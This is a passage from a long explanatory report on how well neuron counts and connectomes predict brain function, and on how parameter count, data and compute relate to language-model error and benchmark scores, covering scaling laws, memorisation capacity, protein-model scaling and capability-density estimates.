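Some of the missing signals don't use synapses. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with a matching receptor. These chemicals include neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. They are best known for neuromodulation, which changes how readily other neurons respond.

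Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release most of these chemicals normally. The mutants' signals matched the wiring better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs, the second neuron reliably responded in normal worms and reliably did not respond in mutants, so these pairs probably communicate only outside synapses. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should have stayed quiet based on the wiring. The mutation weakened or abolished those responses.

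These chemical signals can't be the whole explanation. The 53 pairs are only 4% of those that responded reliably, although the screen would have missed pairs that also communicate through synapses. The engineered worms were unhealthy and moved at a fifth of normal speed or less. Drifting chemicals may also work unusually well in a worm a millimetre long, since they have further to travel in a larger brain.

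Researchers can partly map the chemical signals too. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used gene activity to work out which neurons release particular monoamines and neuropeptides and which can detect them. The resulting networks differed considerably in structure, and the signals mostly travel by routes that are not on the synaptic map.

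The measured signals were also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together without stimulation. This comparison somewhat favours the measurements, because they themselves came from neural activity. But it suggests that someone who wants to know what a worm's neurons will do should record them as well as map them.

### Many settings for one rhythm

The same wiring can also behave differently depending on settings such as the strength of each synapse. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The circuit produces a steady rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order.

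The simulated circuit had three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron, which allowed 135,000 combinations. Pairing each combination with 150 sets of model neurons that differed in their electrical properties gave 20.25 million circuits.

About 4 million of the circuits fired in the right order. Of these, 452,516 (2.2% of all the circuits) also fell within the range of real lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. These successful circuits had very different settings. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

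All 20.25 million circuits had the same number of neurons, so neuron count can't explain why only 2.2% of them worked. Exact synapse strengths weren't enough either, because circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different electrical properties. A later study is titled *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, where intrinsic conductances are the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. If the title is right, those properties, which a wiring map leaves out, affect the rhythm more than synapse strengths do.

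A simulation can show that many settings would work, but not that lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to learn how real ones are built. Prinz and colleagues had some evidence from animals, since earlier measurements of the same neuron in different individuals had found severalfold differences in its electrical properties. Circuits that look alike in normal conditions may respond differently to a disturbance, and *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current can expose such differences. An animal that has to cope with heat, cold and its own changing chemistry may therefore have fewer workable settings than the simulation found.

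### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

The best evidence that wiring can predict a great deal comes from the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped its central brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simple simulation. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The team chose only one value, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier research.

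They then simulated a taste of sugar by activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. In every run, the activity spread through the model and reached a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the team randomly reassigned the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs. The shuffled models had as many neurons and synapses as the original, so the response depended on the pattern of connections.

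The team also tested 164 of the model's predictions in living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off, and 91% held. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen of cell types, most of which had no effect on the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of those (95%), but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 (87%). Of the remaining predictions, 84% held.

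Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar.

The failures mostly involved inhibition or neuromodulation. In the model, neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active has no effect. The model also failed to predict the role of Usnea, a cell type important for feeding. When the team blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off, so Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

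In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) added a second source of information, the circuit's function. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. The connectome gave them about 1.5 million connections but not the neurons' electrical properties or the strength of individual synapses. They assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They adjusted these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings from flies.

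They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with published recordings. Earlier experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that two well-known families of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions.

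Good predictions required both the wiring map and training on the task. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still got the light and dark preferences right, but predicted direction poorly. Networks trained on the task did badly if their wiring data included only which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells.

The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to. Many of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about circuits that lead fairly directly from the senses to a response. In the worm, researchers used the wiring to predict the size of the response in tens of thousands of neuron pairs, most with no obvious shared function. The worm simulation did better when it only had to predict which pairs would respond strongly. Shiu and colleagues expect their fly model to do badly in circuits with a lot of neuromodulation, and cite the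 worm experiment as support.

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain in this way, but in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The researchers had recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected than expected from their positions alone. This links wiring to activity in a mammal, but only as a statistical tendency. Many of the signals that reach these neurons come from outside the mapped cube, so the cube can't be simulated as a complete circuit.

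### Virtual flies in 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention by connecting a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the simulation covers over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the body moves in a physics simulator. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

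Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a pointed reply, described in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. They connected the wiring of a worm, an animal without legs, to the virtual body of a fly and trained the combination, which they called a digital sphinx. After training, the worm's wiring could control the fly's body.

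A lifelike virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that the model captures how a fly's brain works, especially if training has shaped the link between brain and body. A better test would be to scramble the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

A map of the brain alone also omits much of the nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits throughout the body coordinate behaviour, with less central control than people had assumed. Brain neuron counts leave out any of these circuits outside the brain.

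### How complicated is one neuron?

The fly models represent neurons as very simple devices, and a neuron count gives each one equal weight. Neurons in the mammalian cortex may be far more complicated. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured their complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one of them.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) describes networks trained to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire in response to random patterns of input. A textbook neuron that just adds up its inputs needed a network with a single unit. The simulated rat neuron needed seven layers with 128 channels each in the 2020 version of the paper, and the 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers.

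Most of the extra complexity came from NMDA receptors, which sit at synapses and pass more current when the surrounding part of the cell is already active. The effect of one input therefore depends on the activity of nearby inputs. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the size of their network is only an upper bound, since a smaller one might do equally well. Their result therefore doesn't show that each of the brain's neurons does the work of a deep network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated neuron with a model designed to resemble a neuron, with slowly fading memories and inputs grouped into branches. It needed about 8,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. Since the neuron was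 the same, the thousandfold difference in parameter count reflected only how well each model's design suited it.

Even 8,000 parameters may be more than the brain uses, because the networks had to match the exact timing of a neuron's response to random input, and the brain may not depend on all of that detail. The success of the fly models suggests that simple model neurons are sometimes good enough, although many fly neurons are small and probably simpler than a rat's.

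Differences between neurons could still distort comparisons between species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that simulated human neurons are consistently harder to imitate than simulated rat neurons, partly because their branches are larger and more complex. If real neurons differ in the same way, humans have an advantage over rats that neuron counts don't show.

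Simpler neurons might also be an advantage if they allow an animal to have more of them. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) varied the number of neurons and the complexity of each one separately in artificial networks. Increasing either improved performance on two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting text. But with the total number of parameters fixed, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons. On the text task, quadrupling the parameters moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Neuron count therefore affects performance in these networks, but adding neurons eventually lowers performance if each one has to become simpler to keep the parameter total fixed.

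### What wiring fixes and what it leaves open

Signals that travel through synapses can go only where there are connections, so a connectome limits the paths they can take. How much this narrows down what a circuit does depends partly on how many of the possible connections exist. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains. They copied each network's wiring but not its connection strengths, then trained the copy on the same task. When the original had 10% of all possible connections, the responses of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation was only 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases.

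Connectomes are more useful because real nervous systems are sparsely connected. But even sparse wiring and a known task can leave more than one possibility for how a neuron behaves. Among the 50 networks of the fly's visual system, some had a type of T4 neuron that correctly preferred upward motion, while others had it preferring downward motion. The two groups' average errors on the task differed by less than half a percent. Only a recording from a real fly could show which group was right, and researchers could also use that recording to determine how two other types of neuron behave.

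Scrambling the fly's wiring abolished its response to sugar without changing the number of neurons, so the count alone can't explain that response. The count could still be a useful predictor across species, because an animal with more neurons normally has wiring that natural selection has shaped to use them.

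## Training experiments that vary model size, data and compute

AI researchers can train many language models with the same recipe and vary only the number of parameters or the amount of text. This comes close to changing one count while leaving everything else the same, so they can test whether the count has a causal effect. Nobody can do the same with an animal, for example by giving it ten times as many neurons and changing nothing else.

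### A formula for error

These experiments usually measure a model's error in predicting text, also called its loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the error is the average of −ln p over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have an error of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.

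In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues reported that error falls smoothly as models get larger. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed had hundreds of billions of parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the training compute and varied the model's size. A larger model uses more operations per token, so on the same budget it sees less text. At each of nine budgets, error was lowest at a medium size and rose on either side. They summarised all their runs with a formula:

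error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is 1.69, the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. Because the exponents are small, halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

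The formula implied that Gopher, an existing model from Google's DeepMind, was much too large for its training compute. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on over four times as much text. The 6 × N × D approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
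| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted error, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted error, 2024 re-estimate | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla loses 0.03 on the size term but gains 0.09 on the data term. The net gain of 0.06 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.6% to 14.4%. But on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

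The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's predicted error, even with unlimited text, because the formula's size term alone would be too large. This assumes that the formula holds far beyond the range of the experiments it is based on.

### How the formula has held up

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their best fit was

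error = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original constants fitted the data worse because the 2022 paper had rounded them, which matters a lot for an exponent, and because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the new fit agrees with the 20 that Hoffmann's team used and their other two methods supported.

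The new formula halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage. It also raises the size of the smallest model that could match Chinchilla with unlimited training data, from 2.9 billion parameters to about 11 billion. Small corrections to the constants can therefore change an extrapolation a great deal.

The general advice to increase parameters and text together has held up better than the constants in the Chinchilla formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance still held. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the formula does, partly because the data exponent seems to vary with model size. But these methods lead to nearly the same division of compute between parameters and text.

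The best ratio of text to parameters is much less certain. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates it at 60 ± 38 tokens per parameter for the Pythia family of open models. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law in which the best ratio falls as compute grows. For a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a Chinchilla-style formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the revised law gives 20 to 40. Both figures are uncertain because that run is ten times larger than any in the data.

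The results depend partly on the choice of test runs and variables. If larger models in an experiment always get proportionally more text, the fit can't separate the effect of size from that of data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to models trained on Wikipedia and got 4.26 million for A from one set of runs and 239 from another. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) added batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, which changed the implied best model size. The paper cautions, however, that its law may not be the most reliable guide for choosing model size.

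Many developers no longer aim for the ratio of tokens to parameters that minimises error for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Smaller models cost less to run, which can justify less efficient training. The loss of efficiency may be modest. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same kind of text would have an error of 1.95, almost level with Chinchilla, for about a fifth more training compute. The 2024 formula gives a wider gap, with an error of 2.02 against Chinchilla's 1.97.

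### Why size helps

One explanation starts with how many features, such as words or concepts, a model can represent. At each processing step, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. If those directions had to be at right angles to one another, a model of width 1,000 could represent only 1,000 features, but its vocabulary alone can have over 50,000 tokens.

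A network can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy network that compressed many features into a narrow layer and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing one training setting.

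With little superposition, the network represented the most common features and dropped the rest, so how quickly its error fell with width depended on how common the dropped features were. With strong superposition, it represented every feature, and its error was roughly proportional to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because, when many directions share a space with m dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be much smaller than 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference.

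Real language models show a similar pattern. Across four families of open models, the part of the error that depends on size was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues calculated an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla experiments. The number of parameters in those models grows as width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters. That would help explain why reducing error through size requires so many more parameters.

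The toy network is an experiment on superposition, but the evidence from language models is only a numerical match. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements cover the models' output layer and don't identify what drives error in the rest of the network. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether its error changes as predicted. The toy network also lacks the layers that process text, and Liu and colleagues expect the number of layers to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

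Size may also help a model learn things that rarely appear in its training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. They showed mathematically that a network with room for a limited number of features should keep those with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's importance within it. For example, a feature with an importance of 10 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.1, while a feature with an importance of only 0.5 in a task that makes up half the data has a utility of 0.25. A network with room for only one of them should keep the second, but a wider network can keep both.

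To see how this happens during training, the team withheld a rare task for long stretches and then briefly reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned something about the task each time, but training on the common tasks then overwrote it. Wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it when the task returned.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, whose frequency and complexity they controlled. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. This is unusually good evidence that adding parameters can cause new abilities, because the training setup stayed the same and the researchers measured task performance as well as error.

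It doesn't show that those abilities require a large model. In the experiments with small networks, even the narrow ones could have learned any one of the tasks. They failed to learn the rare tasks because the common ones took up their limited capacity. A developer might therefore get the same ability from a smaller model by giving it more examples of the rare task, or by training it on that task afterwards.

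### How much a parameter can store

A billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most two gigabytes, and experiments have measured how much of that space training can actually fill.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. They chose the facts at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate how many bits each biography contained. They then used the models' accuracy to estimate how many of those bits the models had stored. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. At roughly 50 bits per biography, a model with a billion parameters could store about 40 million biographies.

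In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits went unused.

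| Limit | Bits per parameter | Total for 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit number format | 16 | 2,000 MB |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB |

Only the first row is a true bound. The other rows show the most that particular training methods achieved, and other methods may achieve more or less. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with a billion parameters is an extrapolation. Still, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as a reasonable range.

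A model can also store far less knowledge than its capacity allows. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text and showed each useful fact 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half, with no change in the number of parameters.

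Storage limits probably matter less for general skills than for facts. Morris and colleagues put Llama 3 8B's training text at about seven terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text, so it has to get most of its ability from patterns that apply to many texts. In their experiments, models memorised real text until they reached capacity, then memorised less of it as they learned reusable patterns.

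### When larger protein models do worse

Protein language models train on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models train on text. Many of them learn by filling in hidden amino acids. Biologists use these models to predict which mutations will damage a protein, usually without training them on any measured mutations. They compare the probability that the model gives to the mutant amino acid with the probability it gives to the original:

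score = ln (probability of mutant / probability of original)

A very negative score suggests a harmful mutation. In models trained on ordinary language, lower error usually comes with better results on tasks, so one might expect the largest protein models to make the best predictions.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared models' scores with the results of 154 laboratory experiments and found that larger models were not always better. In the ESM2 family, which ranges from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, the 650-million-parameter model did better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. In another family, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than those with 10 billion and 100 billion. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also found that performance peaked at 650 million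 parameters, in a test on 94 human proteins. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, larger models were no better at predicting how strongly antibodies bind, though they were marginally better at predicting stability under heat.

The larger ESM2 models were better at their training task, predicting natural sequences, but this made some of them too confident to rank mutations. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 99% and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other 19. Every mutation at that position then scores about −7.5, which indicates that all of them are very harmful. A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability can't rank the mutations either, because they all score 0.

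Both problems appear in predictions for PTEN, a heavily studied human protein. In experiments, about 20% of its mutations were harmful. The smallest ESM2 model gave most mutations scores near zero, and the largest gave most of them very negative scores. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects. A model with 150 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.55 for the effect on cell growth.

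Predictions were best when models gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. For proteins in that range, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. Larger size therefore seems to hurt predictions mainly by pushing these probabilities too high. Larger models do better on viral proteins because these are rare in the training data, so even large models don't give their amino acids overly high probabilities.

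Another possible reason is a shortage of suitable data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that the ESM2 developers didn't increase the training data along with model size, which may have held back the largest models. *ProteomeLM* reports a clearer case in a model that works with whole sets of proteins. The model's error fell as expected up to 112 million parameters but didn't fall further at 328 million. The developers attribute this to too little data.

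More sequences may not be enough. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested 14 models trained on successive yearly releases of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. The accuracy of their mutation predictions fluctuated instead of improving steadily. In *protein lms*, the blogger arogozhnikov (2026) argues that sequences alone don't contain enough information about the properties biologists want to predict. One of the best models, which also uses protein structures, makes its best predictions at about 110 million parameters, although its error on sequences keeps falling in larger versions.

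Larger protein models are better at some other tasks. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar, 2025) reports that larger ProGen3 models, which have up to 46 billion parameters, generated workable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. Further training on laboratory data also improved their mutation predictions more than it improved those of smaller models. The extra parameters were evidently useful, but comparing probabilities was a poor way to measure what the models had learned.

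### From lower error to capability

People who credit scale with much of AI's progress conclude that it makes models more capable, and controlled experiments support them. When the training recipe is fixed and there is enough data, adding parameters lowers error over a wide range of model sizes. Huang's team also showed that adding parameters can produce new abilities. No comparable evidence supports the idea that adding genes makes an animal more complex.

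But a model's prediction error and its performance on a task can move in opposite directions, as the protein models show. Ordinary language models provide a milder example: Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but produced about as much toxic text when both models wrote freely. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model can lower its average error by doing much better on easy text and slightly worse on hard text. Developers therefore can't use the formula for error to predict which abilities will improve.

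It is also hard to keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. Even Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and data, with a different method for adjusting parameters, a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens and a different mix of sources. These changes may explain some of the benchmark gains. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two models were their only comparable runs at large scale.

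Training every model with identical settings doesn't make a comparison fully fair, because the settings may suit some models better than others. Kaplan's team used one schedule for how quickly training adjusts the parameters, whatever the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less text look less effective than it could be, and contributed to the team's advice to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. A fair comparison may require tuning the settings separately for each model size. Developers also change their training methods from one generation of models to the next, so comparisons across developers and years mix the effect of size with the effects of everything else that developers have changed.

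## Parameters, compute and test results among released models

Comparing released models can show how well size predicts test scores in practice, which is useful to anyone who wants to use a model's parameter count to guess what it can do. But because the models differ in much more than size, a link between size and scores doesn't show that size is the cause.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and models with more parameters tended to do better overall, though with diminishing returns. But newer small models often beat older large ones, so parameter count is a poor guide to performance unless release dates are also considered.

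### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast small models are catching up. They define a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / the model's own parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

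To find the top number, the team trained small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for their error on the test answers. Models that small mostly guess at random on the tests, so the team used larger, finished models to relate error to test scores. Running both formulas backwards converts any score into the size of the reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, that would earn it.

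"Densing Law of LLMs" measured the capability density of 29 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM 3 4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density reached to date doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend the paper calls the Densing Law.

At that rate density rises about 12-fold in a year, so a new model with 5.6 billion parameters should match the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from the year before. A later version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. With that doubling time, the newer model would need 6.5 billion parameters. Both figures describe the best model of each period, and a typical new model would need to be larger to match the same scores.

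They also apply only to the tests the team chose. The 2024 version used five, covering exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. Xiao and colleagues say that other tests or reference models would give a different rate. One of the five, MMLU, was almost useless for separating strong models by 2024, when four of them scored within 4 points of each other, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Near the top of a test, scoring one point higher can correspond to a far larger equivalent reference model. Some developers had also trained their models on material similar to the tests, which inflates density.

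The method also extrapolates a long way, from reference models with at most 800 million parameters to Llama 3.1, the largest model it rated, with 405 billion. Several members of the team work for ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, and the team used MiniCPM's training text for the reference models.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the density gains largely to more and better training text. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and training on more text takes more compute. By Hoffmann's formula, the extra text brings Llama 3 8B almost level with the much larger Chinchilla, and this would raise density nearly ninefold without any improvement in methods. Even if the Densing Law is right, part of the trend it describes may therefore come from developers using more compute to train small models.

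Making a smaller model from a large one doesn't usually increase density. Xiao and colleagues looked at several small models that developers had made by removing parts of a larger one or by training on its outputs. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its larger counterpart.

### Facts that a model has to store

The Densing Law seems to fail for obscure facts. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first posted in April 2026, tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Typical questions ask when a little-known museum opened or what a computer scientist with few citations works on.

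In the revised version, parameter count accounts for 91% of the variation in scores across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Li also found that scores for models of the same size rose by about a tenth of a point a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. If density doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, the gain would be about 1.3 points a month.

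Li ran the same analysis on other tests, using scores that developers had published for 10 to 30 open models.

| Test | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 69% | 0.82 points |
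| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% | 1.99 points |

Li's explanation is that a model has to store facts one by one but can compress skills. For example, a model cannot deduce the year a small sports club was founded. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the answer takes about 9 bits, or two to five parameters at the storage rates found in training experiments. Long multiplication, by contrast, is a single procedure that works for any pair of numbers, and a better training method might teach it to a smaller model.

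Another explanation also fits the results. Developers of small models may have filled the training text with mathematics and code because few customers ask about obscure museums. Scores on obscure facts would then stay flat even if the models could store more of them.

Li's selection of questions also favours larger models. He sorted the questions into levels using a series of increasingly large models, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This must strengthen the link between size and scores. SimpleQA's questions weren't filtered this way, so it is better evidence in this respect, though the comparison includes only ten models.

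Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the first version of the analysis, and the lack of improvement over time held in every check they tried. But they point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law without refuting it.

Li's estimates for closed models, whose developers keep the parameter count secret, proved much less reliable. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but didn't let a model's score on any level fall below zero, which helped small models that guessed a lot. Correcting this and removing 131 faulty questions brought the estimate down to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and changed the scoring, and the revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

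That error band, a factor of about 3.2 either way, is typical of the method. A model with an estimated 500 billion parameters could have anywhere from about 160 billion to 1.6 trillion. The method may also underestimate the size of models that refuse to answer when they are unsure, because it counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

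### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router selects a few experts to use for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

A model's total parameters limit how much it can store, while its active parameters determine most of the computation per token. For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, and active parameters for 41%, as expected if facts are spread across all the experts. Sturgeon and Chan caution that the gap looks larger than it is, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range. When they estimated each count from a model's answers, the typical error was a factor of 1.69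 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters.

Using the wrong parameter count can cause a large error in estimates of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × P × D approximation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters. With total parameters it gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times as much and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

### How well training compute predicts scores

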